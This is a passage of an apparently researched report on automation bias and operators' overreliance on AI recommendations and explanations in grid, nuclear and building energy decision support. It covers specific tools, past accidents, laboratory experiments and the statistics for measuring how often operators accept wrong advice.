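# Automation Bias and Overreliance on AI Explanations in Energy Decision Support

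## The decisions, the tools and how overreliance is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to act on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, without giving enough weight to contrary information. It can affect anyone who uses a decision support tool, which is software that analyses a situation and proposes actions while a person decides. In the energy sector, these tools increasingly use machine learning and large language models, and many explain their proposals, for example by ranking the measurements behind a diagnosis or linking to an operating procedure. The explanation should help the person tell good advice from bad. Experiments are needed to test whether it does, and their results depend heavily on what the experimenters measure.

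In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used the phrase "ironies of automation" to describe how automating the routine part of a job leaves the operator with the hardest cases and less practice at handling them. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that her essay used power grids as an introductory example. They work at RTE, which runs the French high-voltage grid, and they want an AI assistant in the control room. But they warn that persuasive recommendations could lead staff to rely on the assistant and slowly lose their expertise, which would matter most when the assistant fails.

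### Three decisions

Grid operators work in the control room of a transmission system operator, the company that runs a high-voltage grid. They have to keep every line and transformer within its limits and satisfy the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single element. For example, if two identical parallel lines each have a limit of 100 megawatts and each carry 60, both are within their limits. But if one trips, the other has to carry about 120, so the grid already breaks the rule. Engineers call an overload congestion, whether it exists now or would follow from such a loss. A step that relieves congestion is called a remedial action.

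Operators can take remedial action by changing how lines connect to reroute power, adjusting some generation, limiting consumption by a few percent or using batteries. According to Marot and colleagues, they mostly search for a solution by hand, guided by experience, and then validate it in a simulation tool. Timing complicates the search, because switching a connection is quick while starting a power plant can take hours. According to *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, rerouting is cheap, but grid companies leave much of its potential unused because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. A configuration that is good in the morning may be bad by evening, so *GridOptions Tool* treats the whole day as a single problem.

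Wrong advice can look harmless in grid operation. Suppose a tool recommends a switching action that relieves a congested line but would leave a different line overloaded if a certain transformer failed. If the operator accepts the recommendation, nobody will notice the error unless that transformer fails the same day.

In another example, sensors on a cooling-water pump at a nuclear plant show rising vibration and motor temperature, and a diagnostic model attributes the pattern to a worn bearing. VIPER, developed at Idaho National Laboratory, is a tool of this type. The maintenance engineer can order the repair, ask for an inspection or keep the pump running. If the true cause is a clogged intake, accepting the diagnosis takes the pump out of service for the wrong repair and leaves the fault in place. A technician will probably discover the mistake days or weeks later, when opening the bearing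 housing.

A building energy manager faces a milder version of the grid operator's problem. The manager reads a forecast of the next day's electricity consumption and decides whether to cool the building early, before the expensive hours, or to hold a battery in reserve. The forecast is a number, so the manager can follow it partly, and the meter shows by the next evening how far off it was. This gives the manager a chance to learn when the forecast fails, while the grid operator gets almost no such quick feedback.

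*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that electricity utilities already use AI to rank maintenance jobs and forecast demand, tasks that resemble the engineer's and the manager's.

### Tools in control rooms and tools on trial in 2026

The first AI decision support tools have reached working control rooms. Koster's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), gives the example of GridOptions, which recommends switching actions to operators at the grid company TenneT. Koster describes these early tools as one-directional because they give operators context and recommendations but no way to reply with a question or an objection.

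In California, a language-model tool helps staff review planned outages. Owners of lines and power plants must ask the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) before they take equipment out of service, and staff check each request for errors and conflicts. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes CAISO's pilot of Genie, a tool from the software company OATI. Genie uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question and can cite them. A reviewer can ask which maintenance requests might limit a certain transmission path tomorrow and get an answer with references to past requests and operating procedures. Genie's suggestions are advisory, and the operator makes the final decision.

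Genie has since gone into production at CAISO, according to its vendor, OATI. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, summarises a panel at a 2026 engineering conference where CAISO presented the system. CAISO receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and reviewing them takes analysts about 40 hours. Each night the tool processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. In the morning, reviewers get a report with anomaly flags, a chatbot that cites its sources and a map that shows spare capacity by area. The vendor's figures measure speed and volume, but not how often a flag is wrong or how often a reviewer approves a request that should have been flagged but wasn't.

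An audience member asked about missed events. According to Khuhro, the panel suggested benchmarking the tool against classical methods and keeping humans in the loop as a second check. That check works only if reviewers still look closely at requests the tool hasn't flagged, and automation bias makes them less likely to do so.

Other tools are still in research or on trial. AINETUS is an open-source assistant for grid operators that grew out of the European research project AI4REALNET, with RTE and TenneT among the contributors. Its software agents learn by reinforcement learning (trial and reward in a simulated grid) and recommend switching actions and redispatch (changes to the output of power plants) to manage congestion. The *AINETUS* page of LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's energy branch, lists the project at the "Sandbox" stage, the entry level for young projects. Bessa's slides for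 LF Energy, *AINETUS*, show a screen with a live view of the grid, a history of events, notifications about risks, and suggestions the operator can adopt. The design also includes explanations, estimates of uncertainty, and a function that tries to predict when the AI agent will fail. Bessa plans releases up to March 2027. The parent project ends that month, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*.

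In July 2026, the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) announced a trial with Amazon Web Services to develop and evaluate "neuro-symbolic" tools, which combine the pattern recognition of machine learning with explicit knowledge, in this case the physics of the grid (PNNL, 2026). The intended uses include deciding where to shut off power during wildfires and how to keep it flowing during a hurricane. The tests take place in the laboratory's operations centre, which PNNL (2026) describes as a simulated control room, so no live grid depends on the outcome. The July release describes what the tools should achieve but not what operators will see on screen. A concept from Amazon gives some idea of what that might be. In *From Generative to Agentic*, Wang (2026) sketches a control-room "co-operator" that runs thousands of simulations and presents risks, consequences and options, while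 a human makes the assessment.

The PNNL announcement also explains why operators may have little choice about using such tools. Data centres can change their electricity demand within tens of milliseconds, far faster than a person can react, so the laboratory's engineers want software to sort the incoming data first. This sorting determines what the operator sees, so if the software wrongly leaves something out, nothing on the screen shows the omission.

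The trial supports the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for AI in science. For the grid, the department's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve cost and reliability by at least 10%. Its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reports that the first selection includes nearly 300 projects across all fields. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the grid work ranges from studies of new connections to real-time support for operators. One of the larger awards is mainly for planners rather than control-room operators. Brookhaven Lab leads this three-year, $14.2 million project to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, which would help planners judge where the grid can take new loads.

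*NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the national laboratory NLR, presents eGridGPT, an assistant that combines a language model with grid simulations and visual displays to give operators recommendations. One problem it targets is alarm overload, with 1,000 alarms arriving in an hour.

NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, compared switching tools that optimise grid topology and found none that handles thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale. It also judged their user interfaces underdeveloped for control rooms. A recommendation can therefore pass every check on line loading and still be wrong about voltage, so control-room operators have to know which checks the software made.

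### Errors, trust and explanations

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the grid operator carries out a switching action that breaks the N-1 rule. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a reviewer approves two conflicting outages because the overnight report listed neither.

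Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output, whatever the reason. An operator who checks a recommendation carefully, runs a simulation and still misses the flaw has overrelied without showing automation bias. Underreliance is the opposite, rejecting a correct output. Both are useful measures mainly because researchers can count them without knowing the person's state of mind.

Trust is an attitude that people report in questionnaires, while reliance is what they do with the advice. An operator who has little trust in a tool may still accept its proposals at the end of a night shift, and one who trusts it may check every proposal. Yet the people who build these tools often set trust as the goal. LF Energy presents explanations as a way to build the trust that real-world deployment requires, and Khuhro recommends citations and visible evidence for the same purpose. More trust helps only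 when the advice deserves it. An explanation that made operators equally more likely to accept right and wrong recommendations would meet the goal of building trust but make the control room less safe.

Four kinds of explanation are common. One is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the model's output. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the model's average output and adds a contribution for each input until the sum equals the forecast. In the building forecast, if the average is 800 kilowatts and the forecast for tomorrow is 1,000, the display might attribute 150 to the outdoor temperature, 70 to the day of the week and minus 20 to expected occupancy. LIME, the main alternative, slightly varies the inputs around the case being explained and fits a simple model to the results. Both methods describe how the model behaves, and the model can be wrong about the building.

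A written rationale gives reasons for a recommendation in prose, and now usually comes from a language model. A cited source is a reference or link to a document the answer draws on, as in Genie. Stated confidence is a number or range attached to the output, for example "85% likely to be bearing wear". It is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that about 85% of the diagnoses marked 85% turn out to be right. Researchers also work on other forms, such as counterfactual explanations, which show what would have had to be different for the model to give another answer. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) sets out the research plan of AI4REALNET and covers explanations of this kind.

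An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, whether or not that output is correct. A faithful explanation of a wrong diagnosis may expose the error, for instance by showing that the model relied on a broken sensor. An explanation that gives sound engineering reasons is still unfaithful if those reasons played no part in the result.

### Counting overreliance

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects. Researchers also compare the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

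A hypothetical tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right. The operator accepts 931 of the right ones and 40 of the 50 wrong ones, so operator and tool agree in 97.1% of cases. Underreliance, the share of right recommendations rejected, is 19 out of 950, or 2%. Overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations accepted, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If each case has one right answer and the operator finds it whenever they reject a wrong recommendation, the pair gets 931 plus 10 cases right. That is 94.1%, below the 95% that the tool achieves alone. This is a best case, because an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation may not find the right answer.

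In symbols, let p be the accuracy of the AI, u the underreliance rate, o the overreliance rate, and c the share of refused wrong outputs that the person replaces with the right decision. Then:

agreement = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)o

joint accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)c

The formula shows that agreement is a poor guide to overreliance. When p is 95%, raising overreliance from 0% to 100% raises agreement by only 5 percentage points. That increase also misleads anyone who reads high agreement as success. If the operator in the example learned to catch every wrong recommendation, agreement would fall from 97.1% to 93.1%, and a manager watching that figure might conclude that staff were resisting the tool.

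Operators can also agree with the tool equally often but differ greatly in which recommendations they accept. In the table, Operator A is the one from the example. Operator B accepts every correct recommendation and 21 of the wrong ones, and Operator C accepts everything.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 950) | 931 | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 50) | 40 | 21 | 50 |
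| Agreement | 97.1% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Overreliance rate | 80% | 42% | 100% |
| Underreliance rate | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Joint accuracy at best | 94.1% | 97.9% | 95.0% |

A and B would look the same in an agreement log. They might well give the same answers on a trust questionnaire too, since both have used a tool that is right 19 times out of 20, and high trust in it is reasonable. A questionnaire measures overall impressions, which the 50 cases that matter hardly affect.

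Operator C, who has stopped exercising any judgement, still has higher joint accuracy than A. To be more accurate than the tool, A would have to correct at least 20 wrong recommendations, one more than the 19 right ones A needlessly refused. This does not show that blanket acceptance is good practice, because joint accuracy counts every mistake the same. In a control room, a needless refusal may cause a delay or some redispatch, while an accepted error may cause a blackout. Compared with C, A accepts 10 fewer wrong recommendations and refuses 19 more right ones, so A does better if an accepted error is more than 1.9 times as harmful as a needless refusal, and for a grid operator the ratio is plausibly far higher.

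A also cannot save effort by checking only the recommendations that look difficult. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the performance of general-purpose AI as jagged, meaning that leading systems manage some hard tasks but fail at others that seem simple. If a control-room tool uses such a model, its errors may occur in routine cases.

The person's accuracy without the tool also matters because it shows how much harm the advice does. If operators without advice make the same mistakes in 30 of the 50 difficult cases, the tool accounts for only about 10 of the 40 errors. An overreliance rate of 80% with no unaided comparison does not distinguish errors caused by the tool from those caused by the difficulty of the task. Suppose, however, that A would get 90% of the cases right without the tool. A study that compared only aided with unaided work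 would correctly report a gain of 4.1 points but miss that the pair does worse than the tool alone.

All of these measures require somebody to decide which outputs were right, which is hard on a real grid. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed an operator proposed grid configurations and asked whether the operator would switch to each one and, if not, why. They turned the objections into constraints for the software. An operator can evidently have good grounds to refuse a proposal that an optimiser rates as sound. A study that took the optimiser's calculation as the standard would count such a refusal as underreliance.

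Measuring reliance on forecasts takes an extra step, because people can follow a number partway instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. A researcher can set tolerances, for example counting a forecast as wrong if it misses by more than 10% and as accepted if the manager plans within a few percent of it. Or the researcher can ask for the manager's own estimate before showing the forecast and measure how far the manager moves towards it. A manager who expects 800 kilowatts, sees a forecast of 1,000 and plans for 950 has moved three quarters of the way. Missing alarms can be counted too, since a missing alarm is in effect the output "no problem here", and a person who does nothing has accepted it. To measure this, the experimenter has to leave out some alarms on purpose, which is easy in a simulator but unacceptable on a live grid.

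Operating records rarely contain enough information to measure overreliance without experiments. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without that record, a company can count the recommendations its staff accepted but will struggle to tell which were wrong at the time.

### What a small study can establish

Experiments with professional operators are usually small, since few people hold the job and fewer can leave a shift to take part. If 8 operators each see 5 deliberately wrong recommendations and together accept 20 of the 40, the measured overreliance rate is 50%. Its standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 40, or about 7.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to about 65%.

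Even a margin of about 15 points is optimistic, because it treats the 40 trials as independent. Five answers from one person tend to be similar, because a careful operator catches most of the errors and a hurried one misses most. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between one person's answers. With m at 5 and r at 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 40 trials then carry as much information as 18 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 23 points. In the extreme case, where each operator accepts either all five errors or none, there are only 8 independent observations and the margin is about 35 points.

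Comparing two interfaces is harder still. If one group of 8 operators accepts 60% of the planted errors and another group, with a redesigned screen, accepts 40%, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of more than 21 points, even with independent trials. A redesign that cut the number of accepted errors by a third could therefore fail to show a statistically reliable effect.

Planting more errors per person has limited benefit because it lengthens the session. If the tool is right 95% of the time, as it would be in service, 5 errors require 100 recommendations per operator. An experimenter can shorten the session by making the tool wrong more often, but the operators will notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the measured rate will probably be too low. More participants would solve the problem. With 5 errors each, a study would need 77 operators to bring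 the margin down to 5 points, and more once it allowed for the correlation.

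## What operators do when automated advice is wrong or missing

Energy companies encountered both kinds of error long before control rooms used AI. The two best-known cases involved conventional, fairly simple automation.

### Two accidents

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working, and the operators' screens did not show the failure. Over the next two hours, several of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and tripped. Because they saw no alarms, the operators assumed the grid was normal and gave too little weight to calls from neighbouring grid companies reporting problems. The overloads then spread beyond Ohio, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

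The operators made an error of omission, but it is harder to say how much of it was automation bias. Someone whose alarm system has always worked has good reason to assume that no alarm means no problem. The phone calls are better evidence of bias, because they indicated a problem despite the lack of alarms, and some came while there was still time to act. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout also found other causes, including untrimmed trees and failures at the regional body responsible for monitoring the wider grid.

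On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the valve the command to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light did not show the valve's position. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. The high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve pointed to an open valve, but the valve had leaked before the accident, so the operators had a harmless explanation for the reading.

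In both control rooms, the evidence against the automation was available, but it was weaker or more ambiguous than the display. An AI tool can recreate either situation. An overnight report that lists no conflicts looks the same whether the software found none or failed to check. Similarly, when a screen marks a switching action as "done", that may mean only that the software sent the command.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

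Experimenters can measure how often people accept wrong advice by planting an error and counting how many follow it. Accidents can't show this rate, because investigators study the cases that ended badly. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two such experiments with engineering students and a conventional diagnostic aid. The students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, a task the researchers designed to make similar demands to control-room work. The system runs by itself until a fault sets off an alarm. The operator then has to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair takes.

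The first experiment had 56 students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second received a diagnosis for each fault, the third also received a list of actions, and the fourth had an aid that carried out the actions once the student approved them. All the students had spent a day learning the system and passed a test on it. The experimenters told the aided groups that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

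The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got the 19th wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, an overreliance rate of 43%. Each student faced only one wrong diagnosis, so the 42 answers are independent, and the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

Thirteen of the 14 students in the unaided group diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard. Most of the errors in the aided groups therefore came from the advice.

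The aid was still useful overall if every fault matters equally. Students who worked by hand diagnosed about 91% of the faults correctly over the same period, while the aided groups got almost all of the first 18 right and about 98% at best once the 19th is counted. But if the 19th fault is the one that destroys the plant, working by hand might be better, because the unaided students' mistakes were spread over many faults and only one of the 14 students missed it.

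Students with more automated aids did not follow the wrong diagnosis more often. Six did so when the aid gave only a diagnosis, seven when it also listed actions, and five when it carried out the repair. With 14 students in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 37 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a large effect.

Automation did affect how the students checked diagnoses. They made nearly 98% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, but about 91% for the most complex faults, which also required them to change a setting and watch the result. The group with the most automated aid skipped more of these checks than the other groups, mostly the test on the system itself. A grid operator faces a similar temptation to skip steps when a proper check means running a simulation instead of glancing at a line's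 loading.

When the experimenters removed the aids for the last session, the students who had used the most automated aid were slightly worse at keeping oxygen within its limits than they had been at the start. They showed no such decline in diagnosing faults. The other aided students had become better at controlling oxygen. This is a small example of Bainbridge's irony, limited to the skill that the aid had taken over.

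### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Failure to check explains only the other 7 errors.

Computer logs show that students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than before, presumably because something didn't fit. Those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students still carried out the checks but had stopped taking in what they saw.

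They tested this idea in the second experiment, with 88 engineering students and only the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what the values were. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything. Four of the other five could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four had trouble recalling the readings.

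Eleven people are too few to say how common each pattern is, but the result is a problem for any company that relies on logs to confirm that operators checked the advice. Of the 29 students who made the error across the two experiments, 16 would have passed a review of whether the operator opened the right screens before approving a switching action.

The second experiment also varied the students' prior experience with the aid. Half saw the aid fail at the start of the session, and half saw no failure until the end. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. Each combination had 22 students, and the table shows how many followed that final diagnosis.

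| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

An earlier failure cut the rate from about 20% to about 5%. A longer run of correct advice made no reliable difference, though one might expect people to grow careless as an aid keeps being right. But the longest session lasted only two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months and years of real work, which a laboratory can't reproduce.

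Among the students who worked through the longer sessions, an early failure also affected trust more briefly than checking. Reported trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. As trust returned, these students still made about 97% of the necessary checks, compared with 92% among students who had seen no failure. A trust questionnaire at the end of the third block would therefore not have detected most of the early failure's effect.

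Overreliance rates vary. With the same type of aid, 5 of 14 students followed the first wrong diagnosis in one experiment and 9 of 44 in the other, a difference that chance could explain. Two earlier studies from the same laboratory found rates of 21% and 75%. None of these figures can be taken as the rate for control rooms, but even after a clear warning and a day of training, a substantial minority of participants, and sometimes a majority, accepted a wrong diagnosis that the instruments contradicted.

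### AI support in a simulated chemical plant

Research on AI-based aids in similar settings is newer, and its study designs are less suited to counting cases of overreliance. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. Two groups used paper procedures, one of them with alarms sorted by importance. A third group had on-screen procedures, and a fourth also had an AI system that detected faults and recommended specific actions.

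Each participant had an hour of training and then dealt with three equipment failures. In the easiest, a pressure controller failed and the participant had to set a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the valve itself had failed, and the participant had to work this out and switch to a backup. In the hardest, a temperature controller failed and the manual control didn't work either. The researchers introduced these faults into the plant but did not make the AI system give wrong advice, so the experiment shows how people use AI support that is meant to help them but provides little evidence of how often they would accept bad advice.

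The project also compared 25 people who used the AI system with 23 who did not. The AI group reacted and responded faster in the first two scenarios, but the groups did not differ reliably in the hardest one. The researchers concluded that the system reduced workload, but the evidence is weak. Overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire were about the same in both groups, and only frustration was clearly lower with the AI. Average heart rate was also lower, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

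The most worrying result was that the AI group had worse situation awareness, which means knowing what the plant is doing and what it is likely to do next. They did worse on questions about this while they worked, but when participants rated their own awareness after each scenario, the groups did not differ. The AI users may have understood less without noticing, which would make it harder for them to spot a bad recommendation.

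The two groups answered somewhat different questions, however. According to Amazu and colleagues, participants without the AI had to say which alarm they should verify first and why another had gone off, while those with it had to explain what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. Many participants got their first question around the sixth minute, but the AI group could get theirs as early as the second, with less time to look around first. These differences could explain some of the gap in situation awareness.

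The researchers' notes show both underreliance and careless reliance among the students in the AI group. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had too little time to read a procedure. Several did not notice a suggestion when it appeared. Others tried to follow the AI and the procedure together, thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. Some of those who did use it skipped crucial steps and failed to fix the fault.

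Participants also ignored human advice. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none concentrated on it alone because so many other alarms were sounding. An operator in that position may disregard an AI recommendation for reasons that have little to do with the AI.

### One expert and a grid recommender

The experiment closest to grid operation had a single participant, a power-systems research engineer with a doctorate, experience of real-time control-room operation and previous jobs at several utilities. Researchers at PNNL tested ACAT, an early prototype that uses a neural network to recommend remedial actions when a simulation shows a breach of the N-1 rule. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* that they settled for one person because the study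 took a lot of time and the COVID-19 pandemic restricted access. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) gives the detailed results.

Over three part-days, the engineer worked through seven scenarios on a standard test grid, once with ACAT's recommendations and once without. He had an operations manual and could ignore the tool, which he often did. In four of the seven scenarios, he took longer with ACAT. In one, he needed 918 seconds with the tool, although he had solved the same problem without it in 468 seconds the day before. He told the researchers that interpreting the recommendations took longer than solving the problem himself.

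Part of the trouble was that ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, so the engineer had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it. ACAT also recommended load shedding (cutting off customers) far more often than an operator would. Operators treat load shedding as a last resort, and the engineer found a solution without it in every scenario. His trust in ACAT averaged about 2 on a five-point scale in five of the scenarios, compared with just over 3 for the written procedures.

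The researchers describe the operator's behaviour as disuse of the tool, but not all of it should count as underreliance. Refusing a proposal to cut off customers is good judgement if the operator can avoid doing so, even if the proposal would have kept every line within its limits. Whether a refusal counts as underreliance depends on who decides which recommendations are correct, as it did for the operator who rejected an optimiser's grid configurations in the work of Westerbeck and colleagues.

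ACAT may have helped in two scenarios, where the engineer solved the problem with less disruption to the grid when he had the tool, based on a score that adds up the changes an operator makes. In one of these scenarios he had already seen the problem, so practice may explain the improvement. In the other he used ACAT first and still did better with it. In four scenarios his score was worse with the tool. One engineer and seven scenarios are too few to show which pattern would hold.

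One scenario tested what happens when a familiar tool is missing. The software that normally checks the effects of losing a line could not find a solution, so the engineer had to work from the procedures, with or without ACAT. He got the grid back within its limits with ACAT and very nearly did without it, but he still rated the procedures as much more trustworthy than ACAT. He had told the researchers that he hadn't used ACAT long enough to know how reliable it was, which seems a fair reason for caution after a few hours.

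An operator who doubts the software may put too much confidence in himself. In another scenario, the same operator found a set of actions that removed every violation in a trial simulation. When he applied them to the simulated live grid, he left out one step he was confident he didn't need, and some violations remained.

### Do the laboratory results apply to professionals?

Most of the people who followed wrong advice in these experiments were students, and professional operators could be more or less likely to follow it. Operators know their plant, work in crews and have procedures for checking one another, which could help them catch errors. But they may also have used a reliable tool for years and have more to attend to than a student in a two-hour session, which could make them less likely to check its advice.

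Simulator research with licensed nuclear operators is the main evidence that the laboratory results may not carry over. In laboratory tasks, the more an automated system does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for this trade-off among operators in a realistic nuclear simulator and did not find it. They argued that a pattern from simpler laboratory tasks might not appear in complex work.

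Christopher Wickens, Onnasch, Manzey and Angelia Sebok replied that this was not a proper test. They objected to the type of automation in the study and to how it measured situation awareness, and they thought it might have had too few participants to detect an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the burden was on others to show that the trade-off applies to real work.

The objection about numbers is serious, but it applies equally to studies that find an effect in small groups of students. The dispute is also about whether more automation makes failures worse, which is a separate question from whether operators follow wrong advice at all. In the life-support experiment, 43% of the aided students followed a wrong diagnosis, even though the error rate did not rise with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning could therefore be right about the trade-off even if overreliance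 is common.

Evidence from aviation suggests that professional experience is not enough to prevent people from following wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots a conventional aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid's information was right, the pilots made more correct decisions than they did without an aid. When it was wrong, they made fewer. They followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing, which fits the trade-off that Jamieson and Skraaning question. Pilots have much less time to decide than most grid operators, so the size of the effect may differ for grid operators.

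The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has compared novices and professionals more directly. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports that earlier work at the facility found similar workload among novices and operators in simplified nuclear control-room tasks. This supports using students to study routine steps such as checking a valve or reading a gauge, but it doesn't show that students and professionals respond alike to wrong advice. The researchers say they have not yet examined trust among experienced operators.

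### Hesitation and underreliance

Grid operators seem to be cautious about automation. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators considered automation essential because volatile power generation makes it more work to balance supply and demand. But they were concerned about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, and past experience with too many tools and outdated systems had made them hesitant.

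The answers describe attitudes rather than reliance, and 15 respondents are too few to show how widespread the concerns are. But the survey adds a reason for underreliance that is unrelated to the new tool's quality, which is that operators who have had to put up with poor software may be slow to use a good tool. The PNNL engineer's complaint about having to translate bus numbers shows how quickly a small flaw can add to that reluctance.

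In one of the NRC's experiments, which used conventional automation, novices also reported only moderate trust in a highly reliable system, with average ratings in the mid-50s on a scale from 12 to 84. Watkins and colleagues interpret this as undertrust and warn that it could lead operators to step in unnecessarily. They may be right, but the ratings alone can't show it. Someone who scores 55 might accept every correct output and still check each one carefully, which is presumably how the researchers would want a reactor operator to behave.

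A company that responds to the accidents and the student experiments by telling its staff to distrust AI could lead them to reject good advice instead of following bad advice, which is also harmful. The early failure in the life-support experiment had a more useful effect, because the students checked more thoroughly but kept using an aid that was nearly always right.

### The test that is still needed

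None of these experiments measured how often professional energy operators accepted deliberately wrong advice from an AI system. The life-support experiments included deliberately wrong advice, but the participants were students and the aid was conventional. The chemical-plant experiment used AI but included no deliberately wrong advice. The grid pilot included none either, though it was the only one of the three with a participant who had worked in the industry.

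AI4REALNET, the European project behind the AINETUS assistant, has built much of what is needed to test how operators respond to wrong advice. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's summary of the project up to September 2025, describes 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios across electricity, railways and air traffic, along with protocols for testing workload, trust and user experience with people. It reports progress on the tools and test methods but gives no results from operators. Some scenarios include simulated failures and cyberattacks, but these test how well the AI copes. To test operators' responses to bad advice, researchers would have to make some of the AI's recommendations wrong on purpose.

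The researchers would have to count how often operators accepted those errors, because measures of workload, trust and user experience would not show it. Such a count is also missing for GridOptions, the tool already in use at TenneT. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues say in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that GridOptions reduces both overreliance and underreliance by showing evidence for and against several options. This is the reasoning behind the design, and only a count of accepted errors could confirm the effect.

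In another NRC experiment, Watkins and colleagues had 31 novices work through 45 steps of nuclear plant procedures with conventional automation that assessed each step. The automation gave the wrong outcome on six steps, and participants had to approve or override it every time. The errors covered different kinds of work, from checking an instrument to changing the reactor's power. Researchers could adapt this design to see which steps people check least carefully, and the approval for each step would leave a clear record of what they accepted.

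If 31 grid operators each saw six wrong recommendations, the researchers would have 186 chances to observe overreliance. At a true overreliance rate of 50%, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points if the answers were independent, and about 11 with the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier. That would be precise enough to distinguish a control room where operators accept a fifth of the errors from one where they accept half. The researchers would also need an unaided group, as in the life-support experiment. Finding 31 operators for the aided group alone would probably take several grid companies. An error rate of 13% would also make the tool seem less reliable than one a company would put into service.

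## Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

All the students who followed a wrong diagnosis in the life-support simulator could have opened the readings that contradicted it. An explanation might have pointed the students to them, or it might have given the students a reason to stop looking. Experiments, nearly all outside the energy sector, have found both effects. Researchers have two main accounts of how explanations affect overreliance.

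According to the competence-signal account, people treat the presence of an explanation as evidence that the system is competent. A maintenance engineer who sees a diagnosis of bearing wear above a ranked list of sensor readings may assume that software able to produce such a list is good at diagnosing pumps. The engineer may then accept the diagnosis without asking whether the readings point to the bearing.

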